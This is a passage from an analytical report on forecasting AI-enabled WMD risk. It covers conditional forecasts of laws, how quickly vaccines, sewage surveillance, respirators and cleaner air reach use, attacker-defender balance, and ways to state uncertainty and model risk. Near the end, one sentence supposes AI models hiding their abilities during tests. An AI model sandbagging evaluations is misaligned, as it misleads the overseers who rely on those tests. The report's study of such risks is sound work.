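If a single forecast already allows for future laws, readers can't see what its author assumed about them. Separate forecasts with and without the law are clearer. A forecaster could write, "If AI crosses both thresholds, the annual risk is 1.0% without the rule and 0.64% with it, assuming 80% coverage, full compliance and 90% effectiveness, and that half the blocked attempts succeed by another route." A reader who expects three quarters of them to succeed by another route can replace 0.64% with 0.82%.

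A forecast of the risk without a new measure should include existing protection, since there is usually some. Righetti's 1.0% is the risk if nobody adds mitigations but suppliers keep doing their current screening. Suppose that screening now covers half of attempts and a new law would raise coverage to 80%, with effectiveness and displacement as before. The share of attempts remaining would fall from 77.5% to 64%, so the law would reduce the risk by about 17%, from 1.0% to 0.83%. Crediting the law with the full 36% reduction would count existing screening twice.

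A forecast can account for uncertainty about adoption by assigning a probability to each possible outcome. The figures below are invented and based on an assumed 2028 risk of 1.0% without the new American screening policy.

| Outcome by 2028 | Chance | Attempts prevented | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funding-based policy continues | 50% | 10% | 0.90% |
| Congress extends screening to all suppliers | 30% | 30% | 0.70% |
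| The government drops the policy or doesn't fund it | 20% | 0% | 1.00% |
| Weighted average | | 14% | 0.86% |

A hospital planner who has no influence over Congress can use the average, but a senator deciding how to vote should compare 0.90% with 0.70%, because the vote helps determine which outcome occurs. Publishing only the average would prevent that comparison. It would also make the forecast harder to judge later, because readers couldn't tell a wrong guess about politics from a wrong guess about screening.

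Forecasters should not base their probabilities on one election result. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Forecasters can also watch for specific steps, such as Congress funding NIST's work, a committee merging the House and Senate screening bills, or the AI Office imposing its first fine. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* likewise preferred measurable indicators to broad scenarios, and wanted the indicators tied to "if–then" thresholds for action.

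Laws may also be more likely to pass in futures where AI seems more dangerous. The Senate negotiations on an AI safety bill, for example, followed alarming cyber incidents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, and a law would cut either risk by 30%. If the chance of adoption is 30% in both cases, the average risk is 0.91%. If the chance is 10% in the safer case and 50% in the more dangerous one, the average risk falls to 0.86%, because the law is more often in force when there is more risk to remove. This benefit disappears if the law comes only after an attack.

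## How quickly defences improve and reach use

Delaying an attacker's access to AI reduces later risk only if defenders use the time, so forecasters also have to estimate how fast defences improve. A new defence must be invented, tested, approved, manufactured and deployed, and it protects people only once it is used. AI speeds up some of these stages far more than others.

Different defences also change different parts of a risk estimate. In Righetti's model, a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. Cleaner indoor air that halved that chance would also halve the annual probability of an epidemic. A drug that halved deaths once an epidemic had started would halve expected deaths but hardly change the probability of one. A forecaster who reports only the probability would therefore miss almost all of the drug's benefit.

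| Defence | Part of the estimate it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Detection of nuclear material | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
| Cleaner indoor air | Chance that a release spreads |
| Wastewater and genomic surveillance | Spread and deaths, if a response follows |
| Vaccines and drugs | Deaths, and also spread if stocks already exist |
| Respirators | Deaths, including those caused when essential services fail |
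| Antidotes to chemicals and radiation | Deaths |

### Vaccines: the Bundibugyo outbreak

A natural outbreak in 2026 shows how long the stages take. In May, Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, caused an international emergency in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response of CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. CEPI awarded funding to three vaccine developers within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of one vaccine for the first trials. Researchers gave volunteers the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time this took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

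Finding out whether a vaccine works took longer. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the first participants in an efficacy trial received a vaccine made for this virus on 30 November, more than six months after the emergency began. By then the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, and regulators had not approved any vaccine against the virus.

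Faster design would have saved little of that time. The same was true of Covid-19. Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the first Western authorisations did not come until December. Running stages in parallel can save more time. The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses of its vaccine when the efficacy trial began, and most of them will go to waste if the vaccine fails.

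The outbreak is an imperfect guide to an attack. Lurie and Kelland describe local surveillance and contact tracing as far too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout. A richer country might do better, but vaccine developers might be less prepared for the virus an attacker used.

### Where AI saves time

| Stage | Where AI can help | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Proposing and ranking designs | Confirming them in a laboratory |
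| Testing | Choosing candidates and trial sites | Waiting to see who falls ill |
| Approval | Drafting and checking documents | Officials' judgement of the evidence |
| Manufacture | Improving production methods | Building plants and making doses |
| Deployment | Predicting where doses are needed | Money, transport and staff |
| Use | Answering people's questions | Earning people's trust |

Better tools for invention do not necessarily make the whole development process more productive. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* notes that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012. The number fell more than 100-fold even though laboratory tools improved enormously. AI may reverse the trend, but the Belfer Center adds that AI-designed drugs still have to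 go through animal and human trials.

AI could help more by allowing vaccines to be designed before an outbreak. In June 2026 Gavi's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* reported that a vaccine developed by University of Cambridge researchers and designed entirely by AI had been tested in people for the first time. Some developers hope to design vaccines against viruses that do not yet exist (Gavi, *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?*). Researchers can check in advance that such a vaccine is safe and produces an immune response, but an ordinary efficacy trial has to wait until people are catching the virus, so part of the delay would remain.

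Governments can complete most of the steps in defending against known viruses before an attack. In September 2026, for example, health organisations launched a global stockpile of mpox vaccine, so only deployment and use remain for the next outbreak. Kaelber argues that defence against AI-enabled biological risk depends mainly on the ability to counter known viruses, because AI tools can modify existing viruses but cannot yet invent wholly new ones that infect people. If that is right, stockpiles address most of the near-term danger. They would also reduce the risk in Righetti's model, in which attackers make known viruses.

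The size of these stocks depends on budgets. In July 2026 American health agencies asked for $53.3 billion over three years for medical defences against pandemics, drug-resistant infections and all four kinds of WMD, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. If funding stays flat, they will get $20 billion. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the request lacks a cohesive plan, so forecasters should not assume that more money would improve protection proportionately.

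### What twenty days of warning is worth

Doctors usually discover an outbreak when patients fall ill and someone orders the right test. A virus that spread quietly for years, as HIV did, could infect many people before doctors detected it. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a project of SecureBio, tries to catch such viruses by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage without deciding beforehand what to look for.

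Most wastewater monitoring tests mainly for pathogens that officials have already chosen. The American national system, which works this way, grew from 209 sites in September 2020 to more than 1,500 by December 2022, covering about 47% of the population, so deployment can be fast when an emergency brings money. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes CASPER, a network that searches for unexpected pathogens. It released data from 1,206 samples that 27 sites collected over two years, which is about 45 samples per site, or one every 16 days if every site took part throughout. At that rate, an outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about ninefold between samples.

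Cheaper sequencing allows earlier warning of an outbreak. The NAO estimated the price at under $1,000 per billion read pairs (short stretches of genetic code read from both ends), an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. If eight times as much sequencing reveals a virus at an eighth of the prevalence, the same budget finds an outbreak three doublings sooner, or 15 days when infections double every five days. The real gain depends on the virus, and the NAO says its early data covered gut viruses very well but that other kinds need far more sequencing. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) used data from four studies on 11 viruses to estimate the method's sensitivity and cost. AI can help recognise a suspicious sequence, but staff still have to collect, transport and process the samples.

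A doubling time of five days is realistic for a fast epidemic. The Belfer Center records seven American Covid-19 cases on 31 January 2020 and more than 1,600 on 13 March, which implies a doubling every 5.4 days, though wider testing accounts for some of the increase. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner lets responders act when there are one sixteenth as many cases. The table compares detection at 100 infections with detection at 1,600, assuming that infections keep doubling until the response takes effect.

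| Days from detection to an effective response | Total infections if detected at 100 | Total infections if detected 20 days later, at 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 6,400 |
| 30 | 6,400 | 102,400 |
| 50 | 102,400 | 1.6 million |

Responding 30 days after early detection achieves the same result as responding 10 days after late detection, so saving 20 days at either stage has the same effect. The benefit of early detection can be more than sixteenfold if responders have a fixed capacity. A health service that can trace the contacts of 1,000 infected people could contain the outbreak detected early if it acted within 10 days, but not the one detected late. If the response takes long enough, the benefit disappears. After 100 days, the doubling rule gives more than 100 million infections even with early detection, so in a city of ten million the virus would have run out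 of people to infect in both cases.

Israel had a response ready in 2013, when routine sewage tests found poliovirus in the town of Rahat. Officials began mass vaccination with an existing vaccine, and no child was paralysed. The United States was less prepared for Covid-19. Officials declared a public health emergency when they knew of seven cases, but the president did not proclaim a national emergency for another six weeks. The Belfer Center reports that the country still has no federally required protocol that links a warning signal to a response.

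Early warning also helps less when a disease spreads slowly. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) gives more than 7,200 confirmed Bundibugyo cases by 13 September. From then until 30 November, total cases grew at a rate that would double them in about 104 days. At that rate, acting 20 days sooner means acting when total cases are about an eighth lower.

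### Respirators and cleaner air

Respirators and cleaner air work against many pathogens, including ones nobody has identified. Most of the technology for both already exists, so AI can do little to make them available sooner.

Reusable respirators, which are masks with replaceable filters, cost $20 to $40 each and last for thousands of shifts, compared with about $1 for a disposable N95, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended that the US government start by buying 200,000 for about $10 million. If 50 million essential workers needed one (an illustrative figure), that purchase would cover 0.4% of them. Equipping all 50 million at $30 each would cost $1.5 billion, or 3% of what the health agencies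 requested.

How much money reusable respirators save depends on how long workers would otherwise wear each disposable mask. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) estimated that a stockpile for health workers serving a million people would cost $74,000 to $127,000 a year with reusable respirators, and $512,000 to $1 million with disposable masks changed for every patient. If workers wear each disposable mask for longer, the disposable stockpile costs $87,000 to $160,000, and most of the saving disappears. The stronger argument for reusable respirators is protection. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis which found that disposable masks would not keep indoor workers safe from a disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza.

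Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light can also remove or kill airborne pathogens in buildings. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a test of far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that appears to be safe around people. It cleared airborne bacteria as effectively as 184 air changes an hour, compared with the five or more recommended in US workplace guidance. The article's author works for a non-profit that studies the technology, and a result from one room is a poor guide to a whole city, where people also infect one another in places without the lamps. Founders Pledge's *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light can cut airborne spread by 30% to 75%. It judges far-UVC to be still expensive and calls for more research on eye safety, ozone and indoor pollution.

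Whether such a reduction stops an epidemic depends on how contagious the disease is. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, spread has to fall by 60% for the outbreak to shrink, which is within Founders Pledge's range. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so spread has to fall by 93%. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that mass use of measures to clean indoor air would reduce the spread of a measles-like pathogen by 68%, so each infected person would still infect about five others. Because the same installation could prevent one epidemic but only slow another, forecasters should estimate its effect separately for each type of pathogen.

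### Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats

Chemical weapons can kill within minutes, which leaves no time to develop or distribute a new treatment. Survival depends on whether emergency workers recognise the exposure, decontaminate people and have the right antidote nearby. AI may help identify an unfamiliar chemical from sensor readings or find better antidotes. Researchers cannot ethically poison volunteers to test an antidote, so American regulators can approve one based on its efficacy in animals, which leaves more doubt about how well it works in people.

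Radioactive contamination is easy to measure once someone thinks to look. In Goiânia, Brazil, scavengers opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine in September 1987, and about two weeks passed before anyone identified radiation as the cause of the resulting illnesses. Four people died. Training doctors to suspect radiation might have saved more time than a better detector. Some drugs treat radiation injury, but the cleanup can take much longer than the medical response.

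Detecting nuclear material before an attack makes the attack less likely to succeed. Customs officers already scan cargo for radiation at many ports and borders. AI can help them distinguish threats from harmless sources, such as ceramics or patients who have had medical scans. It cannot increase the radiation that nuclear material gives off, and highly enriched uranium gives off only a weak signal. AI will therefore probably reduce false alarms more than it extends the range of detectors.

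### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI speeds up attack much more than defence, because AI tools improve quickly while defensive infrastructure has to be built. They compare the attacker's information with the defender's equipment, but attackers also need a laboratory and materials. Their argument is stronger about scale, because an attacker needs one working laboratory while a government may need millions of respirators or doses.

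Before a release, defenders have an advantage because they need to discover a plot only once, while the attacker must keep it secret at every stage. This is the reverse of what is often said, that defenders must protect everyone and an attacker has to succeed only once. If each of five stages has an independent 20% chance of exposing a plot, only about a third of plots stay secret through all five. After a release, defenders have to protect many people but not necessarily everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others on average, a vaccine that completely blocked infection would stop the disease if 60% of people took it.

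Slow approval handicaps defenders, since attackers don't need a licence. But attackers also go without the evidence that licensing requires, so they may not know whether their weapon works. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, approval was not the longest delay. The World Health Organization announced on 4 November that its advisers had recommended two vaccines for the efficacy trial, and participants received the first of the two 26 days later.

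Even with flat funding, American health agencies would have $20 billion for medical defences over three years, far more than any terrorist group could spend. But the money may not be available when it is needed. CEPI lacked $128 million it needed for its Bundibugyo vaccines 100 days into the emergency, and Abramsky (2026) reports in *Experts Sound the Alarm* that since the start of 2025 American states and localities have lost about $11.4 billion meant for pandemic response.

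Defenders can also hire specialists, buy equipment and run trials openly. Kaelber expects AI biology tools to deliver cures before harms, partly because the medical uses are so attractive. Progress at the invention stage supports this, since an AI-designed vaccine has reached human trials, while the AI-designed viruses announced in August infect only bacteria. However, the cures Kaelber describes include drugs for single patients, whereas defence against an epidemic requires mass production. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) also expects AI to speed up vaccines and diagnosis, but says that physical laboratory work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, a limit that applies to attackers as well as defenders.

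Sharing data should give defenders another advantage, because hospitals and laboratories can pool their observations while attackers work in secret. But the United States does not require federal, state and private laboratories to use compatible systems, according to the Belfer Center. A forecast should count this advantage only where hospitals and laboratories already share data.

Attackers are likely to benefit first from any given advance. A person with access can use a new model the day it is released, while defenders have to take whatever they invent with it through every later stage. The defenders' advantages are larger, but most of them depend on work done before an attack. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat. That attention would help most if it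 also covered factories, trials and purchasing, as well as design.

### Forecasting invention apart from deployment

A forecaster who treats a newly invented vaccine as a working defence will understate the risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that researchers invent a certain vaccine by 2028. If they do, there is a 60% chance that it passes its tests and gains approval by 2030, then a 50% chance that factories make enough, and then a 70% chance that enough people take it. The chance of a working defence by 2030 is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 17%, so a forecaster who used the 80% chance of invention would overstate it almost fivefold.

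With these hypothetical figures, the overall chance would rise only from 17% to 21% if AI made invention certain. It would rise to 27% if governments paid for factories in advance and raised the chance of sufficient supply from 50% to 80%. News of a breakthrough in design should therefore change a forecast less than news of a completed trial or a signed purchase contract. For respirators, the first two stages are already complete, so the forecast depends almost entirely on spending and use.

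### Defences that discourage attempts

Defences can also reduce the number of attempts. The imaginary group described earlier chose a WMD attack over a bombing when it expected a 3% chance of success, but not at 2%, so a defence that lowered its expected chance to 2% would have changed its choice. In Righetti's model, if better defences cut both the attempt rate and the chance of spread by a third, the annual risk would fall by about 56%. Counting only the effect on spread would give a fall of 33%.

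*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a strategy that combines detection, readiness and response with attribution, the ability to establish who was responsible. Attribution matters most for states, which have more to lose from retaliation than an unknown individual does. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) urges governments to build layers of defence before anyone has shown that AI-enabled biological weapons work.

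A defence can deter only attackers who know about it. Governments can publicise the size of a vaccine stockpile or the results of a response exercise without revealing exactly what their monitoring would miss. Deterrence is hard to measure because groups seldom explain why they did not attempt an attack. Some groups may want panic more than deaths, and others may switch to a pathogen that the stockpile does not cover. A forecaster should therefore report the direct effect of a defence separately from any assumed fall in attempts, and include the possibility that attempts do not fall.

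## How to state uncertainty in a threat assessment

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that he later asked the colleagues who had agreed to this phrase what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

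Writers on AI and weapons of mass destruction can make the same mistake, usually about much smaller probabilities. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) notes that writers can express uncertainty as exact values, ranges or phrases, and that the language itself may confuse readers. The table adds three other forms and shows where each works best.

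| Form | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal scale | Events with a chance of at least a few per cent, such as whether a law passes | Most WMD estimates fall into the lowest band |
| Interval | Quantities such as the date AI crosses a threshold or the number of attempts a year | Readers can't tell one expert's doubt from disagreement between experts |
| Conditional forecast | Governance and defences, which depend on people's decisions | Readers drop the condition |
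| Scenarios without probabilities | Questions on which experts cannot agree on a model, such as how AI would affect a nuclear crisis | Readers may treat all the scenarios as equally likely |
| Bayesian network | Factors that influence one another | It needs many probabilities that nobody has measured |

### Words for small probabilities

Two organisations have tried to fix the meaning of words for probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, binds all US intelligence agencies and sets out seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives climate scientists a scale that starts lower, with "exceptionally unlikely" for 0% to 1%.

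Neither scale suits an epidemic of the kind Righetti models. He puts the annual probability at 0.15% now and 1.0% if AI crosses both thresholds. Both figures are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale, so the label would hide a sevenfold increase. The American scale has no band as low as 0.15%. On that scale, a 1.0% annual risk is "almost no chance" over one year, but over ten years it comes to 9.6%, which is "very unlikely".

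Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret the same word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. A numerical probability and the period it covers are therefore safer for rare attacks. Words are adequate for more ordinary events, such as Congress passing a screening law, and for crude chemical attacks by armed groups, which have happened often enough to fall in the higher probability bands.

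The IPCC does not allow its writers to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know how likely something is. Some of the people who answered 50% in Lugar's survey may have meant that they didn't know.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well supported that judgement is. Suppose two analysts both think that 1% of groups of a certain kind will attempt an attack. One has counted ten attempts among 1,000 groups. The other has a vague impression, worth about as much as having observed one attempt among 100 groups. If the next group they study makes an attempt, the first analyst's estimate rises to 1.1% and the second's to 2.0%. The first analyst had reason to be more confident because the original estimate rested on more evidence.

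ODNI tells analysts to base their confidence level on their reasoning, the quantity and quality of their sources, and how well they understand the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "we judge with high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule. They must also state the assumptions an argument depends on, explain what follows if those are wrong, and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgement.

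The IPCC bases confidence on the evidence and on how far experts agree, and rates it on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat these levels as probabilities. They ask authors to give a probability for an event only if confidence is high or very high. With weaker evidence, authors should give a range, an order of magnitude or only a direction of change.

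Under those rules, analysts assessing WMD risk could say that more capable AI would raise the risk, and perhaps give an order of magnitude, but they could not give a figure such as 0.15%. That seems too strict for a government that has to set a budget, since officials who receive no number will supply their own. The American practice of letting analysts state a likelihood with low confidence is more useful here, as long as they also give a range.

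Under the IPCC guidance, authors also rate two findings separately when one depends on the other. This fits AI forecasts well, because assessors can then express low confidence about when AI will cross a threshold and higher confidence about what would follow.

In practice, people struggle to keep likelihood and confidence apart. A 2019 paper released by NIU (2024), a university for American intelligence staff, argues that the two rest on largely the same factors. In its example of two invented countries, an analyst could plausibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it would make no sense to say "almost certainly" with low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

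The same objection does not apply to very low probabilities when a base rate supports them. An analyst who knows nothing about a particular group can still reasonably think it very unlikely to start an epidemic this year, because hardly any group ever has. WMD threat assessments normally combine low likelihood with low confidence.

NIU also found that repeated revisions of the guidance had not ended the confusion, and that most assessments seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. Readers learn little from a label that most judgements receive, so writers should give their reasons for choosing it.

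### SaferAI's method: from a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method that SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, uses to turn test scores into estimates of harm. The method is intended for WMD as well, but has been tested in depth only on cyberattacks.

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks this produced 560 combinations, which they cut down using past cases and plausibility.
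2. Break each scenario into parts: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success at each step, and the harm if the attack succeeds.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI, mainly from historical records. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
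4. Choose indicators of AI capability for each part. These are mostly benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what each level of capability would mean. A typical question is how likely an attacker is to complete a step if a given task is the hardest that the AI system can solve. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. Each gives a best guess, a low and a high value, and the chance that the truth lies between them.
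6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation on the answers to get a distribution of yearly harm.

The method makes explicit how much a better test score should change the estimate, a judgement that most assessments leave out. But one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI has experimented with language models that simulate the experts.

Biological weapons would be harder to model than cyberattacks because we have no record of successful, sophisticated attacks from which to estimate the baseline. Finding suitable indicators is also a problem, because Murray and colleagues accept only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, and some biology benchmarks may already be saturated.

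Three of the method's simplifications probably make its estimates too low. It does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people may try once success looks likely. It assigns zero probability to routes that the model omits. And the experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average harm, so they miss some of the most extreme outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise modelling those outcomes separately, which matters most for diseases that spread from person to person.

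### Starting from the threshold

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) try to establish when an AI system has made a risk intolerable, so that a company or regulator knows when to act. They object that most companies' thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model just below the line as safe, and that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" let a company move the line. Many companies also compare a new model with earlier AI models instead of with people who have no AI, so a large increase can look normal if it happens in small steps.

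Their alternative is to split a threshold into measurable parts and connect them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Analysts choose the variables, draw the arrows, and fill in starting probabilities from tests, incident records and experts. New evidence about one variable then changes the probabilities of the others.

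In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold. A laboratory trial would give a positive result 80% of the time if AI has crossed it and 10% of the time if not. A positive result would raise the analyst's estimate to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%.

Suppose that better AI also helps defenders, so the chance of greatly improved defences is 60% if AI has crossed the threshold and 20% if it has not. The trial did not test defences, but its result makes it more likely that AI has crossed the threshold, and so raises the chance of greatly improved defences from 32% to 51%. If such defences halve the risk, and the risk without them is 1.0% if AI has crossed the threshold and 0.15% if it has not, the overall risk estimate rises from 0.30% to 0.57%. An analyst who updated the estimate for AI but left the chance of improved defences at 32% would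 get 0.68%.

Networks quickly become unwieldy as connections are added. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of their values. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show an attacker and a defender reacting to each other. This makes it a poor tool for modelling a nuclear crisis, where each side's next move depends on the other's last one.

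SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network for its final calculation, so the two methods differ mainly in their output. SaferAI's method estimates the amount of harm, which a government can compare with the cost of a defence. The threshold method estimates the probability that a risk has become intolerable, which a company can tie to a rule such as pausing a release. Jackson and colleagues chose phishing (fraud by deceptive messages) as their case study, which is common enough to supply far more data than any WMD threat would.

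### Stories with odds attached

Both methods need someone to think of the scenario first. *Dark Speculation* proposes a regular process for this, which starts with an agency writing a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency adds the result to a running total, publishes the result and the total, and writes another scenario. American insurers already do something similar when they estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks for a federal programme.

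The proposal divides events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Each round moves an event from the third group to the second. For example, a scenario with an annual probability of 0.1% and a million deaths adds 1,000 expected deaths a year to the total. An analyst who never writes scenarios, but has a 40% chance of thinking of this one anyway, will count only 400 of them on average.

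Separating the people who write scenarios from the underwriters who assign probabilities to them should also reduce alarm. A vivid scenario can seem likely because it is easy to picture, and its writer has a reason to defend it. Underwriters, who don't have that reason, can give a dramatic scenario a probability close to zero.

However, nobody can check the underwriters' estimates against real losses. The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* assumes their errors average out to zero, in which case adding scenarios brings the total closer to the truth. If underwriters all misjudge unfamiliar weapons in the same direction, adding scenarios will not correct the error. The total will also be too high if two scenarios describe the same attack in different words.

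Publishing WMD scenarios carries a further risk. A scenario detailed enough for an underwriter might also help an attacker, and al-Qaeda took up biological weapons after noticing how much its enemies worried about them. An agency could publish the estimates and keep the narratives confidential. The process would be most useful for routes that nobody has considered. For known weapons, the main difficulty is estimating the numbers, and another scenario would do little to help with that.

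### Checking a model that has no outcomes

In September 2026, researchers behind SaferAI's method and the threshold method jointly published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. The researchers accept that nobody can validate a model of catastrophic attacks in the usual way, by comparing its predictions with what happened, because the model is meant to help prevent such attacks.

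One suggestion is to check parts of a model. A laboratory trial, for example, can test an estimate of how many novices succeed. Researchers can also vary each input to see how much the result changes. If it hardly changes, an error in that input matters little. This second check can show that a model is fragile, but a stable model can still be wrong.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are best read as lower bounds, because no model covers every route to harm. Such an estimate can still help a government decide which defence to buy first, but it cannot show that an AI system is safe enough to release, which requires an upper bound. As with Righetti's model, the true risk could still be below the estimate if the figures for the included routes are too high.

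The workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions produce similar results, and that differences in the results show which assumptions matter. Models can also give different estimates of the risk but rank the available policies in the same order, and that ranking may be enough for a decision.

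Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share sources. Two models whose attempt rates are based on estimates from the same few experts will agree on that rate even if it is wrong. WMD models also can't be weighted by past accuracy, as weather models can, because none has a track record.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend logging every assumption and the evidence for it, so that analysts know which estimates to revisit when something changes. Most participants thought that updates should follow events such as the release of a much more capable AI model, not only a fixed schedule.

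### When the uncertainties move together

Most current models treat their inputs as independent because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly as inputs are added. Five inputs have ten pairs, and ten inputs have 45. Jackson and colleagues say that assuming independence is rarely justified.

The four uncertainties in an AI-enabled WMD forecast are related. Faster AI progress may make attackers more able, but it may also improve defences and frighten governments into stricter rules. To see how much this matters, suppose an attack causes a disaster only if the attacker makes a working weapon and the defences then fail. The probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 1%.

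| How the two probabilities are related | Possible values of their product | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% (a quarter of the time), 0.1% (half), 0.01% (a quarter) | 0.30% |
| Both high or both low | 1% or 0.01%, equally likely | 0.51% |
| One high when the other is low | Always 0.1% | 0.10% |

Each probability averages 5.5% in every row, but the mean risk differs fivefold between rows, and the spread in risk varies from a hundredfold to none. Readers of an assessment therefore need to know how the factors are related, as well as the range for each one.

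The two probabilities could move together or in opposite directions. A government that neglects biosecurity may have weak screening and weak hospitals, which would make both probabilities high. Fast AI progress could help both attackers and defenders, which would raise one probability and lower the other. The relationship may also depend on the year, because attackers are likely to benefit from an advance before defenders do. Rapid progress could therefore raise the risk in 2028 and lower it in 2035.

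One practical solution is to choose a shared cause, such as the pace of AI progress, and estimate everything else separately for each of its values. Experts could say how strong they expect laws and defences to be if progress is fast, and then if it is slow. Murray and colleagues allow for such shared causes and point to one that could affect every scenario. If AI models hide their abilities during tests, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

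### How an average can hide a split

Suppose five experts put the annual risk of an attack at 0.01% and five put it at 1%. The average is about 0.5%, which none of them believes. It can still guide spending, but it doesn't show that one piece of evidence might settle the dispute and change the estimate a lot.

Averaging each part of an estimate separately can cause a larger error. In another invented case, one expert expects 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.01% chance of success. A second expects one attempt a year with a 1% chance. They disagree about who the attackers are, but both expect 0.01 successful attacks a year. An analyst who averages their answers for each part and then multiplies the averages would get 50.5 attempts, each with a 0.505% chance of success, or about 0.26 successful attacks a year, which is more than 25 times what either expert expects.

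SaferAI draws all the inputs for each run of its simulation from a single expert. This keeps each expert's reasoning intact, and a split between experts appears as separate peaks in the results. The assessment should describe those peaks, because an average or interval alone would hide them.

The way analysts collect opinions can also hide disagreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. ODNI requires analysts to point out significant differences between agencies. A useful account of a disagreement includes how many people hold each view, what they base it on, and what evidence would change their minds.

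### A specimen assessment

The specimen below takes its risk estimates from Righetti's model. The even chance that AI crosses the thresholds is invented.

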